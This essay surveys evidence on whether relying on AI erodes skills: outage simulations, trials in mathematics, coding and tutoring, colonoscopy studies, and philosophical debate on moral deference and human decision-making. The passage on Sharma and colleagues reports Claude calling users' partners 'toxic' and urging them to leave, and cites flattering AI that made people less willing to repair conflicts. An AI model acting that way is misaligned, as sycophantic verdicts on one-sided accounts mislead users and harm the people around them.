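The organisation with the best checker keeps no routine practice. When the checker fails, its staff do only a little better than untrained people, who would catch about 13 per cent of errors. It starts retraining at once and nearly closes the gap within ten periods, but the errors it missed in the meantime have already caused harm. Gan and Gan give a separate example of an organisation that loses 10 per cent of its capacity each period and whose new training takes four periods to have any effect. It must begin an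 outage with 1.37 times the capacity it needs in order to have enough until the training takes effect.

These results come from a simulation, and real organisations may lose skill faster or more slowly. The better checker is still worth having on average. Over a long run that includes outages, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, while the one with the worst misses 15.0 per cent. During outages, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3 per cent and the one with the worst misses 23.0 per cent. Whether the lower average justifies the greater risk during outages depends on how serious the errors made in an outage could be, and on whether somebody might time an attack to coincide with one. The result also assumes that people and checkers are substitutes. Where a tool's output needs an expert to interpret it, a better tool could make expertise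 more valuable.

### Fifteen fraction problems

The models rest on the assumption that people practise less when they use a machine, and several recent experiments test the consequences. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised online trials. In the first, people worked on 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

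The second trial repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The table gives the results for the final three problems, after the AI was removed.

| Trial | Recruited | Analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, comparison | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
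| Fractions, improved | 667 | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 201 | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first trial is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a person with AI could pass that test without being able to do fractions. This removed 26 per cent of the comparison group and only 3 per cent of the AI group, so the comparison group lost most of its weakest members. In the second trial, the researchers based exclusions on three easy problems that everyone first did alone. The gap shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

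Part of the gap comes from practice that the AI users missed, since people don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. The comparison group had just practised and had seen the correct solution after every mistake, while many of the AI users had copied answers. Another part seems to come from the AI users being less willing to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to feel that unaided work takes too long, and that they don't find out what they could have managed alone. The trials measured neither of these directly. They also didn't retest the participants later, so the effect may have worn off within hours.

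In the second trial, results varied widely with how people used the assistant. The 61 per cent of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the comparison group, and those who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89 per cent. The groups had done about equally well on the three opening problems. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may simply have cared more about fractions.

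### Learning something for the first time

Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tested never-skilling more directly. They asked 52 software engineers to do a task with a programming library that was new to them. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67, according to Lenharo. The AI group's average was therefore 17 percentage points, or about a quarter, lower, though reports often call this "17% lower". The AI group did worst on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check the assistant's work.

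The difference was 0.738 standard deviations, which is large for a single session. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, notes that the AI group didn't finish significantly faster, so on average they learned less without saving much time. Within the AI group, those who asked for explanations learned the library fairly well, but those who had the assistant write or fix their code scored far lower. That comparison is only suggestive, because the group had about 26 people and they chose for themselves how to use the assistant.

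The largest of these classroom experiments provides stronger evidence because the researchers decided what kind of help each pupil got. Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,000 high-school pupils learning mathematics. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface, some with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. By Fan's account, pupils who used the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without AI. Pupils who got hints scored 127 per cent higher in practice and did not do detectably worse in the exam.

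Both versions used the same underlying model, so the harm came from how the chatbot was set up to help. Pupils with the guarded tutor more than doubled their practice scores. Their exam results showed no clear loss, but they also didn't show the large gain a teacher would have hoped for. Practice scores with either tutor are evidently a poor guide to what a pupil has learned.

Some of these losses last for weeks. In a trial of 120 undergraduates (Barcaui, 2025), those who could use a chatbot freely while studying scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who studied in the traditional way.

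Trainees can also acquire a flawed skill that looks like a sound one, which Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call mis-skilling in *AI as Teammate*. They cite an experiment in which medical students who read misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who had no explanation, and the misled students' confidence no longer reflected whether they were right. Mis-skilling may be harder to correct than never-skilling, because a doctor who knows she can't read a scan will ask for help.

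### When people decide for themselves whether to ask

People outside laboratories can usually decide how much help to take. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gave participants this choice while they solved logic puzzles. Each puzzle had six objects and five rules that determined their order. Participants solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. In two of the conditions, they could press a button that revealed, always correctly, where one object belonged. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each press deducted 0.1 points in one condition and 0.18 in the other.

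Wu and colleagues analysed data from 124 people. Those offered cheaper help asked for it about twice as often, an average of 6.7 times per person against 3.3, but the numbers varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did.

People in all three groups tended to improve. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, by 1.66 where help was expensive and by 1.32 where it was cheap. This order is consistent with help displacing learning, but the difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups was not statistically significant by the usual standard. In the final round, accuracy was about the same in all three groups, but people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had help. These results can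 be explained by slower improvement with cheap help, without anyone having lost a skill.

Once the researchers allowed for initial ability, the share of time a person spent working alone before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests didn't. Each extra minute of solitary work, out of 20 minutes, went with about 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers in the final round. People chose how long to work alone, so persistence or interest could explain both that choice and the improvement. Still, the result fits the pattern among Liu's hint-seekers and the engineers who asked for explanations.

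### The colonoscopy dispute

These experiments mostly test beginners or brief sessions. The best known evidence that experts lose a skill through AI comes from four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the patient's large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Skill is usually measured by the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

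Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors' centres introduced software that marks suspected adenomas on the screen in real time, which was available on some days and not on others. The paper, *Augmentation or erosion?*, compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after. The fall of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

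Critics replied in the same journal, and Margondai and colleagues summarise their objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. Only 19 doctors took part. The researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so the doctors may have hurried on days without the software. Two other measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become worse at seeing them.

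The first objection has some force, because HMP Global Learning Network reports that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in people aged 60 or over as in younger people. But after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma once AI had been introduced were still only 0.69 times what they had been before. For the objection to hold, some other difference between the patients would have to explain the fall. The objection about the other measures is weaker than it sounds, since advanced growths are uncommon and a study of this size could miss a real decline in finding them.

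The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall in detection rates appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, which they took as a sign of a genuine change in behaviour. They also said that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher rates. That difference could reflect a change in behaviour or chance, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, with or without new equipment.

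A Norwegian trial has since tested how doctors perform after they stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a simpler measure that needs no laboratory report.

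| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. Among the 13 doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

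This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes an odds ratio as low as 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The software didn't help these doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase (one did 14), and doctors in training improve over two years anyway, so their improvement could hide a loss of skill.

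The studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were using AI on some days and working without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and fade once the software is gone. The Polish team wrote that constant exposure could leave doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without AI. That explanation is consistent with a temporary effect, because it describes a lapse of attention more than a lost skill. A patient examined without the software is no better off if the cause is inattention, but inattention calls for a different remedy from lost skill. The evidence from colonoscopy so far fits inattention better.

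### Trials in which people came out ahead

In other trials, people performed better unaided after working with AI. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had people practise responding to others with empathy, doing the work themselves while an AI assessed their attempts and advised them. According to Fan, the trial involved 968 people and improved their skill by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant to use as they liked. Those with access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had used it to generate text did better only while they had access to it.

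Results from workplaces are mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than seniors who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but more of them did well and more did badly. The researchers thought AI had sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others, so an average of zero can hide harm to some of them. In a call centre, workers who had been using an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it, though answering customers quickly is very different from exercising judgement.

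### Skills people might let go

Even a proven loss of skill need not be bad. Time spent keeping up one skill can't be spent on another. If a machine does a job reliably and will remain available, a person may do better to let that skill fade and learn something that the machine makes newly useful. Satellite navigation has weakened people's ability to find their way, but few drivers would give it up to regain that ability. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted by Lenharo, hopes that awareness of the problem will lead people to think about which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to outsource.

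This seems right, and it is a good reason not to count every decline as damage, but it applies best to skills that other skills don't depend on. Liu and colleagues point out that although anybody can do fractions on a calculator, a child who never masters them will struggle with algebra. The one group of pupils whom calculators seemed to hold back was still learning the basics. An adult who stops doing fractions has already had the benefit of learning them.

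It also matters whether the person still has to check the machine's work. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's trial did worst at finding errors, and a company that let that skill decline while relying on its engineers to review AI-written code would have reviewers who could no longer do the job properly. New skills might make up for the loss, but the trials generally tested the skill that people had practised with AI and didn't look for others that might have grown in the time saved.

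### What the better arrangements have in common

The good and bad results differ mainly in who does the thinking. People tended to learn less when the AI supplied the answer, and they kept or gained skill when it explained an idea, gave a hint or criticised an attempt they had already made. Fan is cautious about how far this explanation goes. In the strongest trials, researchers assigned people to different kinds of assistant but could not control whether they thought for themselves. One pupil can click through hints until the answer appears, while another can work out why a finished answer is right.

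More effort isn't always better. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) found that students who got direct advice on what to fix had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who got only questions to reflect on. A beginner who doesn't know what is wrong with her essay can't do much with the question "How could you improve this?" The trial measured revision, which is a step towards learning but doesn't guarantee it.

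Being tested without the machine also seems to help, especially when people know the test is coming. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming website where people are free to practise with AI. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so looked for likely signs of it, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. Ordinary users with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly more slowly, gaining about 6 per cent less than average. These signs weren't clearly linked to slower improvement among users who had reached supervised contests that ban AI. The prospect of the contest may have made them practise properly, but Yao favours another explanation, that the qualifying rounds had already removed anyone who didn't.

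Schools can choose a tutor that holds back answers, and can still set exams without the tutor. Workplaces have a harder problem, because the fastest way to do today's work is usually to let the machine do it. The law therefore requires practice in some dangerous industries. Gan and Gan report that an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Operators must also pass a yearly operating test and rehearse emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

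A court could set a similar minimum by having judges decide one bail case in five without the risk score. It would also need to keep records of that practice, and such records are easy to neglect. The Federal Aviation Administration began encouraging American airlines in 2013 to let their pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency could not tell how often they did.

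## Whether moral and personal decisions may be handed over

A pilot who lets the autopilot land the plane has done nothing wrong, as long as the landing is safe and she keeps in practice. People tend to feel differently about moral and personal decisions. Suppose a woman's elderly mother can no longer live alone. The daughter could move her into a care home, or give up her own job to look after her. She asks a chatbot, which recommends the care home, and she follows its advice. Even if that was the right choice, many people would think there was something wrong with how she made it.

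### Taking an expert's word on right and wrong

Philosophers were debating whether people should rely on others for moral judgements before chatbots existed. A patient who takes a pill because her doctor says it works is being sensible, even if she can't explain how it works. But a person who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend told her so seems to be missing something. Philosophers call the friend's statement moral testimony, and they disagree about why relying on it should be any worse than relying on the doctor.

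Moral deference may be troubling because nobody can tell who the moral experts are. Sarah McGrath has pointed out that anyone can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but a person can check a moral adviser only against her own moral opinions. That makes deference risky, but it doesn't explain why deference looks odd even when the adviser is certain to be right. Robert Howell (2014) imagined an app, "Google Morals", that answers every moral question correctly. He still found something troubling about relying on it, because a belief taken from the app has no connection with the user's feelings or her other beliefs, and so does little for her character.

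Alison Hills gives the best known explanation in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She accepts that a friend's word can give someone moral knowledge, but thinks it usually can't give moral understanding, a grasp of why something is right or wrong. A person with this understanding can follow an explanation, put it in her own words, and work out the conclusion from the reasons, even in a similar case where the reasons differ a little. Hills thinks this matters because it helps people act well when nobody has advised them, and lets them justify themselves to those they affect. She also thinks an act has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Moral acts differ in this way from taking a pill, which a patient can do properly without understanding pharmacology.

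On this account the daughter may know that the care home is the right choice without understanding why. If her mother asks for a reason, she can only repeat what the chatbot said. If her father needs care next year, in different circumstances, she will have to ask the chatbot again.

David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that one person's pursuit of moral understanding may do too much harm to others. He describes a man who tends to support his country's wars at first and regret it later, and who has a friend with a better record on such questions. If the man follows his own view, he knowingly increases the risk that he will support an unjust war. Enoch grants that a person who defers lacks something valuable, but he thinks it would be self-indulgent to pursue it when other people might be wronged as a result. Paulina Sliwa adds that much ordinary moral advice works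 by deference. For example, someone who knows she is too angry to be fair asks a friend whether she is overreacting, and believes the answer.

Hills and Enoch would give the daughter different advice about a machine that judges moral questions better than she does. Enoch's argument implies that she should follow it wherever her mistake could wrong somebody else, in this case her mother. Hills would want the machine to explain its reasons and leave the conclusion to her. She has weeks to decide, so she can ask for the reasons and think them over. The two views conflict only if she still disagrees with the machine after that.

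At that point she would need to know how good the machine's moral judgement is. The man in Enoch's example had later come to agree with his friend about several wars, so he had a track record to judge by. Few users have a comparable record for a chatbot. A sensible compromise is to give its verdict some weight without letting it settle the matter. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a similar position for expert fields. It offers a "total evidence" account of when to defer, as an alternative to the view, associated with Raz, that an authority's word replaces a person's own reasons.

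### Two designs for a moral assistant

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" in 2018. They took the idea from Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary being who knows all the relevant facts and is impartial, calm and consistent. Their advisor would also be impartial and consistent, but it would apply the user's own values rather than a built-in morality. A daughter deciding on her mother's care might tell it that her mother's safety and wishes matter most, then her own children, then money. It would look up costs, inspection reports and her mother's medical needs, and tell her which option best fits those values.

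People often fall short of their own standards because they miss a fact or make an exception for themselves, and the advisor would help with this. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that it would respect the user's autonomy, and even increase it, because she sets the standard. If the task is divided into the same steps as the bail decision, she chooses the aims, and the machine gathers the information, makes the predictions and does most of the weighing.

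But few people have a finished list of values to type in. The daughter may find out how much her job means to her only when she seriously imagines giving it up. Giubilini and Savulescu expect the advisor to show her where her principles conflict, so that she can revise them. That would work if she then rethinks them, but much less well if she just accepts the recommendation. On impartiality, the LessWrong essay *live by the claude die by the claude* similarly points out that Adam Smith, Kant and Rawls all asked people to look at a choice from beyond their own position, but expected them to do the imagining themselves.

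Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected in 2020 that such a user is too passive. They proposed a Socratic assistant, which would question the daughter and leave the answer to her. It might ask what she means by "abandoning" her mother, supply facts about care homes, point out that one of her conclusions doesn't follow, and warn her that guilt can distort a decision. She would practise the abilities that, on Hills's account, make up moral understanding.

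People can understand what is right and still not do it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue in *Rage against the authority machines* that people become more disposed to act morally when something inspires them to, not when someone merely tells them how to act. An advisor could therefore be right every time without making its user any more motivated to act morally.

### Moral deskilling

Shannon Vallor raised the worry about moral deskilling in 2015, before either proposal. Following Aristotle, she holds that people learn to judge well through practice. They must notice what matters in a situation, respond with suitable feeling, and learn from the results. If machines take over the occasions for practice, people may never develop the skills that virtue depends on. Her examples include robots that care for the elderly. A son who looks after his father can learn patience and how to recognise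 a frightened person's needs, but he loses that chance if a robot does the work. Vallor didn't think this was inevitable, and she allowed that technology could also improve moral skills.

Vallor's worry applies quite strongly to Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor. Its users practise stating their values but get little practice at balancing them in messy cases, which is most of the skill. The experiments on skill suggest that this would limit their learning, since people tended to learn less when AI supplied the answer. Those experiments mostly concerned mathematics, programming and puzzles, so applying them to moral judgement is an extrapolation. In the trial closest to moral skill, people became better at responding with empathy after an AI criticised their own attempts, which supports Vallor's more hopeful possibility.

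The Socratic assistant comes closer to avoiding this worry because the user does the weighing. But it works only while she is willing to use it, and a tired person can open an ordinary chatbot that will simply answer. Beginners also need more than questions, like the students who revised their essays more often after direct advice. An assistant can also steer the user through its questions, for example by repeatedly asking the daughter about her guilt and never mentioning her marriage, which influences her decision without stating an opinion.

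Neither design helps much with the skill of noticing that a moral question has come up. If the daughter never thinks about her brother, who wanted their mother to live with him, she won't tell the machine about him.

A more forceful kind of machine would stop its user from acting badly. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a population of selfish people and conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect the same in return. An AI that limits what its user can do makes her promise to cooperate believable, so more conditional cooperators begin to cooperate. But the same commitment gives selfish people a material advantage. Conditional cooperators become rarer over time, and eventually nobody adopts the AI. If people can refuse to deal with each other, cooperation can survive, although other outcomes still favour the selfish. The model shows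 how a machine could improve behaviour at first and make good motives less common later, whereas Vallor was mainly concerned with skills. The model isn't evidence about real populations.

### Whether people weigh moral advice

Whether people may hand moral decisions to a machine depends largely on what they do with its advice. If they weigh the reasons for it, even a machine that gives its opinion could improve their understanding. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested how people respond to such advice in three studies, using everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others.

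In the first study, everyone read advice written by a language model, but some people believed it came from a human philosopher. People rated the supposed philosopher as more trustworthy, but the advice persuaded them equally in both cases. In the second, people interacted with a real language model that had earlier given them either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice. The quality of the earlier advice did not affect how much the model persuaded them. In the third, the model supported its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, though absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive.

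Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer separately and accept it if it seems good enough. That is plausible, but a bare recommendation could also persuade people by prompting them to think of reasons themselves, as most people can when the advice is to help a neighbour. So the third study doesn't prove that people deferred. The second study is more worrying, because people who were going to defer should at least have cared about the adviser's record, which is what justified deference in Enoch's example. People's ratings of advice are a poor substitute for that record. In earlier work that Landes and colleagues cite, people rated a language model's moral advice as more thoughtful and correct than an expert's, but that doesn't show the advice was right.

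*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Moscow in which 165 people answered 18 dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. The researchers work in a laboratory at Sberbank, a Russian bank that also develops AI. A control group answered without any influence. A second group answered in a video call with six actors who posed as participants and all gave the same answers. The remaining participants believed they were hearing an AI, but a researcher was playing recordings of a robotic voice. Some heard only its answer, while others also heard a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the supposed AI chose an answer that went against generally accepted morals.

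Venerina and colleagues scored each person's distance from a set of reference answers, so a lower score meant more conformity.

| Source of influence | Average score | Spoken and written answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 1.12 | 56.15% |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

People conformed significantly less to the AI that gave no reasons than to the AI that gave reasons or to the human majority. Conformity to the latter two did not differ significantly, though with about 40 people in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

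After speaking, participants wrote down their answers individually. People in the human group often wrote something different from what they had just said, so many of them had agreed with the group in public but kept their own opinion. Those who heard the AI's reasons almost always wrote what they had said. Venerina and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI had changed participants' minds. It may have, but people wrote their answers moments after speaking, when they had good reason to be consistent, and nobody asked them again later. One participant said in an interview that the AI had made the issue clearer and that the decision still felt entirely their own.

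The experiment also had no group that heard reasons from humans, so it can't show that an AI's reasons are special. The paper doesn't clearly explain how the reference answers relate to the scripted ones, which is a reason to treat the scores with caution.

Giving reasons made a difference in Moscow but not in the third study by Landes and colleagues, probably because the kind of advice differed. People will accept an ordinary suggestion without reasons, but they want reasons before they agree to something that seems wrong to them. When the recordings gave none, some participants dismissed the AI as a soulless machine or assumed its developers hadn't finished training it. The reasons were only a sentence or two long, so people's resistance may be easy to overcome.

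### What people ask Claude to judge

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could lead someone away from her own judgement. She might come to believe something false, take her moral judgements from the AI, or let it make choices that ought to express her values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and a more capable one graded the rest. These are the grades for moral judgements and for actions, slightly simplified.

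| Grade | Moral judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user clarify her own values | The user stays in control and gets help with minor or technical tasks |
| Mild | She occasionally asks its opinion but has the final say | She asks for direction on minor decisions |
| Moderate | She regularly asks it to rule on right and wrong | She regularly hands over significant but separate decisions |
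| Severe | She systematically leaves moral judgement to it | She hands over many decisions in different parts of her life |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the risk of severely distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe cases involving moral judgements or actions were less common, but each kind appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe signs of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up roughly 40 per cent of all use.

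People who relied on Claude for moral verdicts had nearly always asked for them. They wanted to know whether they had been wrong, or whether a partner was manipulating them, and they seldom disputed the answer. In some conversations Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. In others people asked for complete messages to send to a partner or relative. A few came back to say they had sent one and regretted it, and some said "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found evidence that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations. They found no confirmed case of a distorted moral judgement, but confirming one would have required the user to recognise the problem and mention it in the same conversation.

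Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations to see how users rated these exchanges. Conversations with moderate or severe signs got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Those in which users seemed to regret a judgement or action got a much lower share. So people like being told what to do, at least until they regret the result. A company that trains its chatbot to please users in the short term could end up encouraging them to defer, although the one training model tested in the study neither encouraged nor discouraged it much.

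The data belong to Anthropic, two of the four authors work there, and Anthropic's models did the grading. More than 95 per cent of the grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" would count as agreeing with a "severe". Deliberate bias seems unlikely, since the findings aren't flattering to the company, but outsiders can't repeat the study on the same conversations. The researchers also couldn't see what people did outside a single conversation, so they couldn't tell whether someone who asked Claude about her marriage had already spent a year thinking about it and talking to friends.

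Helping a user clarify her values is not always safer than giving her a verdict, although the grades also assume it is. If a woman says her husband hit her and asks whether that is acceptable, the chatbot should tell her plainly that it isn't. In most quarrels, though, the chatbot has heard only one side. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which people became less willing to repair a conflict after talking to an AI that flattered them. This also harms the other person in the conflict, so Enoch's concern for people at risk can be a reason not to defer. For choices that mainly affect the user, the benefits of advice are also uncertain. Two randomised trials of sustained AI use, which Sharma and colleagues also cite, found no discernible lasting benefit to well-being.

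None of this shows moral deskilling. Sharma and colleagues set out to measure what happens in a conversation, and they say a person can act against her values once without losing any ability to act on them.

### Decisions that need a human

So far, the person asking for help has still made the decision. An official may instead hand a decision about somebody else to a machine, and some philosophers think this can be wrong even if the machine would decide correctly.

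Joseph Weizenbaum came to oppose giving computers certain decisions after he wrote ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning people's statements into questions. People confided in it, and some psychiatrists began to talk of automated therapy, which appalled him. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he disagreed with the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought that computers ought not to make such decisions even if they could. In his view, a judge understands a defendant partly because she too has been a child, has been afraid and will die. He concluded that people shouldn't give computers tasks that demand wisdom, or use them to replace human relationships that depend on respect, understanding and love. But he doesn't fully explain what a defendant loses if a machine without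 this understanding reaches the right decision.

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that in some cases a machine's decision would itself be an injustice, even if human experts agreed with it. People facing life in prison or the refusal of life-saving treatment are owed what Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect due to anyone simply for being a person. To show it, someone has to understand how the decision will affect that particular person's life, make the decision her own, and tell the person. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and thinks AI can't do it because it has no self-awareness and doesn't share human vulnerability. A judge's or doctor's role also gives her duties to the defendant or patient, which she doesn't fulfil by passing on a computer's output.

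Susienka thinks the people who hand over decisions lose something too. A judge who must impose a harsh sentence on the person in front of her has to ask whether the law is just, but she can avoid the question if she only reports a machine's output.

She doubts that human approval of a machine's decision solves the problem. Officials face pressure to agree with the system, and Karen Yeung, whom she quotes, warns that they can become "moral crumple zones", there mainly to take the blame when something goes wrong. The evidence on automation bias supports this worry. But many hurried human decisions would also fail her test.

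Susienka is less convincing when she says that a defendant deserves a judgement about her own case, not a report about people who resemble her in a few respects. An experienced judge's hunch also comes from earlier defendants, even if the judge couldn't list them. The judge's real advantage over a machine is that she can listen to something nobody thought to record, and reply to it.

### Who pays for a human decision

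Insisting on human decisions does harm if humans decide worse than machines. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges' overrides led to more missed hearings and new arrests. Many of those incidents were probably minor. But a person robbed by a released defendant has a serious complaint if the court knew of a better method. A defendant jailed because of a judge's mistake is unlikely to take much comfort from how much the decision troubled the judge.

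Using a machine conflicts with recognition respect less than it appears to, because the machine's advantage is mostly in prediction, while recognition respect mostly requires someone to hear the person, weigh the reasons and answer for the choice. A court can use the machine's forecast and leave the rest to a judge. Some conflict remains, because a judge who really decides must be free to reject the forecast, even when it is right.

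It also matters whether people can give up their claim to a human decision. Susienka concedes that someone who has experienced biased treatment might prefer an AI judge, and she wouldn't stop people from having one. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason for such a preference. In five studies, people rated AI above humans for enforcing moral rules that somebody else had already settled, because they assumed it had no ulterior motives. That assumption is only partly safe, because the organisation that sets up the system may have ulterior motives.

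Giving people a right to a human decision, which they can waive, works best in medicine, where the patient who chooses between a human and a machine also bears most of the risk. It works less well for bail, because a defendant who insists on a human judge may expose strangers to a higher risk of crime that they haven't agreed to. Susienka wants the public to debate which decisions the right should cover, and accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall. That seems reasonable, but it means her argument establishes a drawback of delegation without settling how much accuracy a society should give up to avoid it.

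### What European law grants

European law gives people a limited version of this right. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. For decisions based on contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

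EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities advise that a decision still counts as solely automated if the human's role is token, and that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Criminal courts come under a separate directive, which bans solely automated decisions that harm a person unless a law permits them and provides at least for human intervention.

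Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that help judges interpret facts and apply the law, and those that assess people's credit.

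These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those in courts and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

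Neither law requires anyone to bear the moral weight of a decision in Susienka's sense. If a bank's software refuses a loan and the applicant objects, a competent employee can read her letter, check the file and confirm the refusal. That would probably satisfy Article 22, even if he never spoke to her and gave the case no further thought.

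## Whether thinking for oneself matters when a machine's results are as good

When a bank's software rejects an applicant, she can at least complain that nobody considered her case. It is harder to say what has gone wrong when someone lets a machine make a decision about her own life and it turns out well. Suppose a 19-year-old has to choose between training as a nurse and joining her parents' bakery. She asks an AI that knows her situation and judges such things at least as well as she does, and it recommends nursing. She follows the advice, and ten years later she enjoys her work. She got a good result, so if she lost anything by not deciding for herself, it must be something else.

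### Kant and the comforts of immaturity

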